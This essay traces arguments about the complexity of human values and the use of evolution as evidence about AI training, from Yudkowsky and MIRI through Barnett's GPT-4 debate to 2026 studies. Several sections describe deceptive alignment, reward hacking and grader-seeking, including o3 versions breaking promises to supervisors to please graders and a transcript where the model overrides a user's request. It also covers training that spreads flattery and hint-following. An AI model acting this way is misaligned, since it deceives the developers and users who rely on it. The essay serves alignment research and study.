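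A machine could learn common sense from what people have written. This reasoning overlooks that possibility because it assumes that common sense can come only from shared human ancestry or from a programmer who writes it in. For example, a network trained on many recipes can easily leave squid out of a dish where it doesn't belong.

### Pointing the machine at people

None of these writers concluded that the task was hopeless. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* describes the problem as solvable, though not simply, and recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values", so that the machine would get the complexity of its values from people.

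The most ambitious version is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. A machine would start from detailed knowledge of people, perhaps including their brain states, and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had developed further together.

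Fred might also want to kill Steve, and give as his reason that Steve is dangerous. If the machine found that the real cause was hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified, it would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky names some ways the result of extrapolating a person's wishes can be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, *muddle* is self-contradiction, and *distance* is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. The machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves turned out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop people from destroying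 the cheesecakes that exist. If the result is too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Complexity alone doesn't defeat a plan like this, because the program need not contain the values. Leaving out a small constant again,

*K*(values) ≤ *K*(rule for finding them) + *K*(facts about people).

The rule can be short even if the values are enormously complicated, because the complexity is in facts about people, which the machine can look up. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that extrapolated values might be simpler than present ones, since people might drop desires they have only by accident, such as the desire for regular doses of ice cream. Nobody knows how far this simplification would go, but if they are right, the claim that no short description captures human values would hold for people as they are, and less clearly for people who had thought things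 through.

The difficulty then lies in specifying the rule for extrapolating a person's wishes, because calling a procedure an extrapolation doesn't make it one. Yudkowsky's example is a procedure that replaces a person, Fred, with a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. Muehlhauser and Helm list questions that were open in 2012: which procedure to use, whose values to start from, whether different people's values would converge, and whether a machine could run the process without harming anyone.

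Even learning preferences from choices depends on assumptions that the choices can't confirm. Suppose someone always picks fruit when planning dessert in the morning, but takes cake on seven evenings out of ten. One method of *preference learning* treats inconsistent choices as random errors around a true preference, so from the evenings it would infer that the person prefers cake. But the brain has an older system that repeats whatever worked before and a newer one that represents goals and plans how to reach them. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people who understood both systems might endorse only the newer one, and a learner built on that assumption would infer fruit. Samuelson and Swinkels's model gives some reason for caution about this assumption. In their model, a want that grows stronger when food is in view usefully corrects the animal's beliefs, so the older system may sometimes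 carry information that the newer one lacks.

### What GPT-4 changed

Large language models, which learn by predicting large amounts of human text, provided a way to check some of these claims. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) argued that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now think alignment is easier than they used to think, because OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said.

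Barnett disputed the older claim that it is hard to *specify* human values, meaning to write an explicit function that judges how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person. He did not accuse MIRI of having predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand people. A machine that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgement whenever someone asks, so he thought programmers could soon use such a model as the function. In his view, MIRI had said it was hard both to write such a function and to get a machine to care about it, and the first had turned out easier than expected.

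Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's *preferences*, which is harder and more dangerous than getting a single bit in. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because it improved a part that had never been the obstacle. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, remembered people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care. Their colleague Rob Bensinger said that MIRI had never expected good language ability to solve a major part of the problem, and asked how, concretely, it would make a superintelligence safer.

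The dated passages support each side on a different point. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from 2004, favours Yudkowsky. It rates choosing something nice for the AI to do as about midway in difficulty, and says "the hard part" is designing a framework for a stable goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. One of its examples is a machine trained to make humans smile that acquires a goal it can satisfy with tiny smiley faces. Bensinger's 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, says that a superintelligence may come to understand human values fully and still act on the imperfect goal its programmers wrote. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda says that building a system clever enough to figure out the intended goals is not sufficient. It adds that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not give up contraception.

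Other passages support Barnett. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI "is one of communication", meaning conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". The cake example concerns a mind that wouldn't *know* what to leave out. Bensinger's 2013 essay also supports Barnett in part, since its genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given, but nobody managed to write the right one. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room while filling a cauldron. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal for the broom left out many other things Mickey cares about. He saw the critical work as both designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine's search for actions to the result.

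MIRI treated specifying human values as a serious problem in its own right, but it did not predict that a superintelligence would be ignorant of them. Some of the disagreement is about timing. The early writers expected machines to understand ordinary language only shortly before surpassing humans in general, which would be too late to help. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had foreseen such good language ability so early.

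The April 2016 version of *Complexity of Value* limits its thesis to an AI that must do well "without further looking at humans". GPT-4 is therefore not a counterexample, because its builders trained it on a vast quantity of human writing and its knowledge of values takes up part of a very large network. One reader of Barnett's essay estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome. If values come mostly from the genome, as *Thou Art Godshatter* argues, a network that big has ample room for them. A very small program that judged moral cases well would be much more surprising.

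The same page also compares writing a rule for worthwhile happiness to writing one that recognizes pictures of cats, and calls both impossible to do by hand. Neural networks learned to recognize cats anyway, and the 2017 agenda concluded that programmers should likewise build systems that learn values from data. Barnett similarly argues that the complexity of value rules out writing a utility function from scratch but implies little else about how hard alignment is.

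One of the page's predictions has held up less well. The page argues that because values have no simple core, an AI that does well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail the next unfamiliar one. It adds that an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. GPT-4's reasonable answers to questions nobody had written out for it are evidence against the first claim, since learning from human text evidently carries over to many new cases. They are weaker evidence against the second, because an honest system and a system answering only to win trust would both answer well.

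### A short instruction and what it leaves to do

A commenter on Barnett's essay summarized the argument as a very short program whose only instruction is to ask GPT what's good. A critic answered that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up is also very short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. The comparison shows that a short pointer to human values isn't enough, but it understates what a language model adds. Unlike a stranger on the phone, a model can read the whole context of a decision and give millions of judgements during another system's training.

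The quality of those judgements matters more as the system relying on them gets stronger, because a stronger search goes further into the unfamiliar cases where extremal Goodhart applies. Barnett's standard was a function that judges about as well as an ordinary person, and he thought a higher standard was unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI had written. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* supports him by referring to the judgements "you would make". Extrapolated volition is a higher standard, since it requires the judgements people would make after learning and reflecting a great deal.

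Another commenter argued that once a network has a rich model of the world, the relevant length of a goal is that of a pointer into the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the network has about a billion concepts. Since a billion is roughly 2³⁰, picking one out takes about 30 bits, compared with 8,000 bits for a 1,000-byte specification written from scratch. But a richer model also shortens the description of every other goal. If "what humans value" takes 30 bits, "what gets approval" takes 27, and training favours shorter goals by a factor of two per bit, then the wrong goal is eight times as likely as the right one when both fit the training data. The complexity that evolution gave human values hardly affects this calculation, because all the goals being compared are easy to express in terms of the model.

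### Values in ordinary language

AI companies now write long documents in ordinary language describing the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. Such a document would have been useless for the machines Bostrom had in mind, because it defines high-level human concepts with other high-level human concepts. A trained network has already learned how people use words such as "honest" and "harm", so the document can rely on that knowledge. In the notation used earlier, *K*(*x* | *y*) can be modest when *y* includes most of what people have written, even if *K*(*x*) is huge.

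These documents are therefore poor counterexamples to the claim that no goal written by hand is adequate. People write them by hand, but most of the content is in the network that reads them. What the documents require in borderline cases also depends on how the network interprets them, and those cases will include some that their writers will not have imagined.

Having many values may still make it harder for people and machines to agree on them. Aran Nayebi's 2025 paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* models alignment as a group of humans and AI systems trying to agree approximately on a list of objectives. Nayebi proves that the effort needed to reach agreement grows with the number of objectives and the number of participants, however rational the participants are. He recommends choosing a small set of objectives rather than trying to encode all human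 values.

This advice is hard to reconcile with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which a strong optimizer drives any value left out of its goal to the minimum. One way to accommodate both is to choose objectives that restrain the machine, such as accepting correction and avoiding large side effects, and leave the description of a good future to people. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky said he would rather give a superintelligence goals of that kind than a language model's picture of human morality, but he doubted that a model could learn them from human text, because humans don't have those values. Another participant replied that people write about such ideas, so the training data still contains the concepts.

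The participants also disagreed about how to show that a model *cares*. Yudkowsky treated GPT-4's good answers as predictions. A critic asked how anyone could know that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, and what observation would distinguish the two. The critic argued that if researchers can reliably change how a model behaves, that is real evidence about their control over its motives. A third participant granted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but said the open question was how robustly. He asked whether a model also cares about other things, whether its good conduct extends to new situations, and whether that conduct survives much stronger optimization. He would have been more optimistic if nobody could trick models into dropping their guardrails, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

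## How the later use of evolution, as evidence about training, differs

People who doubt that a model's good conduct would survive much stronger optimization often cite evolution as a precedent, rather than to explain why human values are complicated. They argue that if selection for genetic fitness produced a species that mostly cares about other things, training an AI might also produce a mind that wants something other than its objective, even if the objective is exactly right. In this later use of evolution, selection corresponds to training, fitness to the training objective, and humans to the trained model.

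### From daemons to ice cream

An early full statement is Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an online encyclopedia entry that LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to about 2016. According to Arbital, heavy optimization can turn a system into an optimizer with goals of its own, which it calls a "daemon" of the process that made it. Humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense. Selection on DNA eventually produced brains that could plan, and these brains spread because their goals at first went along with reproduction. Then brains began to share ideas, their abilities grew very quickly, and in the new conditions their goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA.

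In Arbital's AI example, an advanced AI heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems, and the AI is then taken over by a daemon whose goal is something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. Arbital lists four safeguards, at least one of which should apply wherever optimization happens. The optimization pressure could be too weak to create a daemon, which seemed true of every system at the time, or the space of possible designs could be too limited to contain one. According to Arbital, a three-layer neural network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons was probably safe. Otherwise, the AI would have to understand the danger well enough to avoid it, or create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties.

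Humans think their own emergence was wonderful. Arbital agrees, but warns against expecting the next daemon to be humane too, because people judge the first daemon, humanity, by values that emerged with it.

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues applied the argument to machine learning in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which supplied the terms most people now use. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal is a *mesa-optimizer*. The LessWrong Wiki page *mesa optimization* gives "optimization daemons" as an older name for mesa-optimizers. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the model's goal to match the training objective. The paper also describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with some other goal behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal.

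Two essays from 2022 made the argument more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky cited humans as evidence that training hard on an exact, simple objective doesn't create a mind that pursues that objective in new conditions. Nate Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the moment when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use people's taste for ice cream and artificial sweeteners to argue that developers don't get what they train for. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* had also used ice cream as an example, but only to explain human appetites.

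### Two conclusions from one fact

Both uses begin with the fact that people don't pursue fitness, and they differ in almost everything else.

| | Earlier use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| What evolution is compared with | Nothing, since it is the cause of human values | The training of an AI |
| Role of humans | The target: a machine should serve their values | The product: they turned out to want something else |
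| Kind of inference | Causal explanation | Analogy from one known case |
| Conclusion | Human values are too complicated to write down | A model may not want what its training rewarded |
| What would count against it | A short principle that captures what people value | Training that reliably produces the intended goal, even in very capable models and new situations |

Either argument could be right if the other were wrong. Suppose selection had produced a species that wanted only sweet food. Its values would be easy to describe, so the earlier argument would fail for that species. The later argument would still hold, because selection favoured fitness and the species would want sweet food instead. Now suppose engineers find a method that gives a machine exactly the goal they reward. The later argument would be wrong about that method, but the engineers would still have to find a way to reward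 everything people value.

The later argument also covers goals unrelated to human values. Chemists can define a diamond in a sentence, so a company that wants a machine to make diamonds can easily specify that goal. But if the company trains the machine on the number of diamonds produced, the machine might still learn to pursue high readings on the device that counts them.

The earlier use of evolution explains a single history, so it only has to get that history right. The later use needs evolution to resemble training, and the closer the resemblance, the more we should learn from the human case. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that training usually produces unintended goals. If the human case is nine times as likely when such goals are usual as when they are rare, learning about it should raise that confidence to 90 percent. But if peculiarities of evolution would have led to the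 human case almost regardless, the ratio might be only nine to eight, and confidence should rise only to about 53 percent. Most objections to the later use are attempts to show that this ratio is low.

### Traces before 2016

The use of evolution as evidence about training predates *Thou Art Godshatter*. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on the SL4 mailing list why people do not faithfully serve their genes, and what this meant for anyone trying to build a friendly superintelligence. Dai later republished the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. It described two ways evolution could keep people serving their genes, through built-in desires and through beliefs learned in childhood. People had got round the desires with birth control, and the best belief evolution had produced was in a God who wants people to have many children. Dai expected a superintelligence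 to get round its built-in desires just as easily, and to find human arguments for friendliness as silly as that belief.

Dai's one reason for hope was that an AI, unlike humans, might not depend on memes, which are ideas that spread from mind to mind. Builders could make just one superintelligence, or keep several from discussing philosophy with each other. Dai now thinks the message has aged well except for its last paragraph, which made this argument. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they take in memes from the start.

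Hardly anyone noticed the message. Dai had largely forgotten it too, and remembers thinking that inner alignment was a new idea when people discussed it at a MIRI workshop. Dai guesses that MIRI reinvented the idea around 2016.

Yudkowsky came close to the later argument in 2007. *Thou Art Godshatter* says that evolution's criterion "did not successfully quine" (a quine is a program that prints its own code). He meant that selection failed to copy its criterion into the minds it produced, which is the premise of the later argument. But he drew no conclusion about AI from this, and he was pleased with the result because he didn't want future generations to fill the galaxies with efficient replicators. He also blamed the failure on evolution's limits, imagining a human engineer who says that a creature built to plan for fitness "wouldn't have the obvious failure mode where it invents condoms".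 The later argument depends on something close to the opposite, that engineers who train networks can fail in the same way as evolution.

Yudkowsky's *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007) is about people who use selection as a tool, so it looks more like an argument about training. Poultry breeders bred from the hens that laid the most eggs. Some of those hens laid more by bullying the others, and their descendants pecked each other to death unless farmers clipped their beaks or caged them separately. In one unclipped commercial line, 89 percent died by 58 weeks of age. Researchers then bred from the best *groups* of hens. After six generations, average survival rose from 160 days to 348, and the weight of eggs per bird rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms. Yudkowsky compared the first method to a policy at the energy company Enron, which fired the lowest-rated tenth of its staff every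 year and, on his account, ended up with people who were good at gaming the ratings.

The breeders used the wrong measure. They wanted productive farms but selected productive individuals, and better selection fixed the problem. According to the later argument, things can go wrong even with the right measure, because the product may acquire some other goal. One commenter thought the hens were an unusual case, since breeders normally ignore effects on the group and their yields still rise every year.

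In those years Yudkowsky more often stressed how unusual natural selection is. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he complained about people who call both natural selection and design by intelligent minds "evolutionary", because he considered the two almost completely different. That doesn't contradict the later use, since nobody chooses a neural network's connections by thinking about each one. But someone presenting evolution as a model for engineering wouldn't emphasize that difference.

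In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers evolving an AI with human values, since evolution has produced such values once. He finds the idea unpromising because a powerful search may find a design that meets the formal criterion but not the designers' intentions, and because the process might create and harm many minds. His first objection resembles the story of the hens. So the premise of the later argument was familiar by 2014, but of these texts only Dai's message used it to argue about AI, and Dai was writing about desires that builders put in deliberately. MIRI's 2017 agenda does make the later argument, in its remark about contraception.

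### Objections about how evolution works

Quintin Pope, one of the two researchers who proposed shard theory, argued in 2023 that evolution and AI training differ in the respects that matter most. Selection adjusts genes, not the connections in a brain. Genes set up the brain's rewards and its way of learning, and the brain then learns for decades on its own. Even if a brain changed itself only once a second, it would make nearly 800 million changes in a 25-year generation, which is one round of selection, and its children would inherit none of them.

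*Gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, changes a network's connections directly. After each batch of examples, it adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that improves the score. If the network acts on an unwanted motive and its score drops, the next adjustment makes that behaviour less likely. Natural selection had no comparable way to correct an individual's motives, such as a hunter-gatherer's excessive interest in music.

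Pope also thinks the ice cream example is misleading, because it suggests a mind that learned its goals in one environment and then took them into another. Nobody alive today learned what to eat in the Pleistocene. Modern children grow up with ice cream, eat it, find it rewarding and learn to want more. This is like training a new network in a new environment with the same reward, and having it learn to like what it was rewarded for. The lesson Pope draws is to be careful about what to reward, which is much less alarming.

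On the sharp left turn, Pope argues that human abilities grew suddenly because culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned. For a long time before that, nearly everything people learned died with them. Arbital's account also depends on brains beginning to share ideas. A language model starts with much of what people have written down, so AI can't repeat that jump. Something else might cause a sudden jump in AI, but the human case is poor evidence for that.

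These objections leave the earlier use alone. In fact, Pope relies on the same causal story about inherited rewards.

Defenders of the later use reply that gradient descent can correct only what affects the score. If two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they get the same score, so the training data can't determine which one the network ends up with. Yudkowsky illustrated this in October 2025 with an invented story in which a machine seeds a planet with life and later sees that the young of one species learn from their parents. The machine concludes that they will obey it as their creator, because it thinks obedience to a creator is the simplest way for any mind to work. A second machine answers that love, imitation or respect for someone who knows more would have produced the same behaviour so far. Yudkowsky accepts that selection and training favour some minds over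 others, but argues that they don't narrow the range enough to single out the mind the creator wants.

Critics question how narrow the target is. Love and respect are fairly close to obedience, and a creator who asked humanity for some rare metals would probably get at least a few. An inexact match can also be good enough, as Newton's theory of gravity was for landing people on the Moon. People who trust current models think a network that has learned from human writing already has the concept of following instructions, and that training can attach its behaviour to that concept. Their claim is usually about particular training methods, not that every mind is obedient by nature, so a story about how differently minds *could* turn out doesn't refute it.

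### Whether humans really left their objective behind

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, questions whether fitness was ever an objective. Selection favours particular traits in particular places, such as dark wings on moths in one wood and pale wings in another. It may also favour bacteria that make a poison and later favour those that don't. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. If fitness isn't a target, humans didn't abandon it. They still have nearly all the drives that selection gave them, and most people still want children.

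Sotala accepts a weak version of the later argument. A mechanism keeps doing what it does after conditions change, whatever it was originally good for, so nobody should assume that a well-trained AI will behave as intended in new conditions. Sotala rejects the strong version, which says that the human record gives good reason to expect that the AI's behaviour will become almost unrecognizable. People also were not at first intelligent enough to pursue one explicit goal, while developers could train an AI on a single goal from the beginning.

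One reply is that the weak version is worrying enough, because old drives can produce very new behaviour. A reflex like blinking hardly changes from one century to the next, but curiosity and the fear of death don't specify any particular action, so people have to work out how to satisfy them. For nearly all of history, nobody could eliminate a disease, until people with the same drives learned enough biology to wipe out smallpox. A machine that was helpful only as a way to get something else could change just as abruptly once it had better options.

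Changing conditions also don't rule out a constant objective. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed different tactics as its opponents improved, but the aim was still to win. Sotala thinks the human case is different, because AlphaGo's rewards shaped it directly towards winning positions, while humans got a mixture of motives, some of which have little to do with offspring. The defender can answer that rewarding a goal also rewards everything that coincides with it during training, and that evolution had no separate way to select for fitness "itself".

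The first step of the earlier argument is that selection sorts gene variants by one criterion. Sotala's point affects the wording of that step but doesn't weaken the conclusion. If selection favoured different traits in different circumstances, that is another reason to expect creatures with many separate drives.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, accepts that evolution had an objective and argues that it achieved that objective very well in humans. There are about eight billion people and only hundreds of thousands of other great apes. By that measure, humans are a remarkable success for their genes, even though contraception has been available for some time. If an AI served human values as well as humans have so far spread their DNA, people might be fairly happy with the result.

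But we can't infer from population size so far what people will do with much more power. Dai noted in 2003 that whole societies were having too few children to replace themselves while richer than ever. One reader of the republished message doubted that contraception or new ideas were responsible, citing John Calhoun's experiments, in which crowded rats and mice with plenty of food also had fewer surviving young. Another replied that most hunter-gatherers had less privacy than people in Tokyo do. Even if birth rates recover, people who could replace their DNA with something healthier might well do it. Cannell's objection is strong against the claim that humans have *already* defeated evolution's objective, but weaker against a prediction about what will happen as human abilities grow.

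Humans' success at reproducing doesn't affect the earlier argument about why their values are complex. People can have many children and also love music for its own sake, and a large population doesn't make their values any easier to write down.

### Measuring what models aim at

Researchers can now study trained models directly, which makes the comparison with evolution less important. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because a model trying to please the grader acts the same as one trying to please the developers when the grader rewards what the developers want.

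The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in a prompt, or recognize it as a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

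The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on average across 14 coding tests, where the conflict was about matters such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. This check matters because later versions might simply have been better at absorbing documents. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average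 shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and these versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a released model gets. Still, the results are much better evidence that training can produce unintended motives than anything we can infer from hunter-gatherers.

It also doesn't fit the comparison with evolution very well. Humans ignore the criterion that shaped them, while late versions of o3 focused *more* on theirs. With evolution, we can compare only the criterion and what the animal wants, but AI training adds the developers' intentions, which the grader captures imperfectly. A model can therefore fail its developers by focusing too much on the grader, a failure with no counterpart in human evolution.

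The difference may be due to knowledge. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have aimed at it, but a language model has read about graders and training and can reason about them. In one o3 transcript, a user asks for an odd number, accompanying data reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

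Their method can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, because the two would behave alike as long as someone was grading them. The first resembles the imaginary creature in *Thou Art Godshatter* that wanted only to reproduce, while the second is an example of deceptive alignment and fits the later argument closely.

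### The mathematics of selection applied to training

Another group of researchers takes equations from evolutionary biology and applies them to training, without treating humans as an example of anything. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track how common a trait is among a model's answers. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

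Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*].

Biologists call this the Price equation. The first term is positive when answers with the trait become more likely. The second term measures changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait we can judge from the answer alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 percent of its answers. Flattering answers happen to be correct more often, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the other answers by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24 percent, even though nobody rewarded flattery itself.

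To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned reward. The share of correct hints varied across runs, from 10 to 90 percent. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic earns more reward by copying hints that are right half the time. The equation closely matched how hint-following spread during training.

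Their biological example is less convincing. Soubki and colleagues say that a male long-tailed widowbird's tail length correlates with fitness without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully, which suggests that the tail itself helps. Yudkowsky's hens are also an awkward example of hitchhiking, since bullying probably helped a hen lay more eggs.

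The Price equation is true of any change in probabilities, so it would hold whether training produced good motives or terrible ones. It also can't predict which traits will correlate with reward. In an attempt to go further, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them instead of relying on qualitative arguments. They verified it on different models and training set-ups.

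*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominate by the end. A habit such as "check the hint" earns reward in some tasks and loses it in others, while "find out what the grader wants" is useful in nearly all of them.

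These researchers also draw a different analogy from that of the writers who used humans as an example. Arbital compares a whole human to a whole AI. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, takes up the idea that selection acts on *cognitive patterns*, computations inside an AI that influence what it does, such as a routine that picks up trash whenever the AI sees some. Here a pattern corresponds to a gene variant, and it gains influence if training reinforces the actions it leads to. A single AI can then contain many patterns with different aims, much as a person has many drives. But a pattern that represents the grader could compete with all the others, whereas no human ancestor had a drive that represented fitness.
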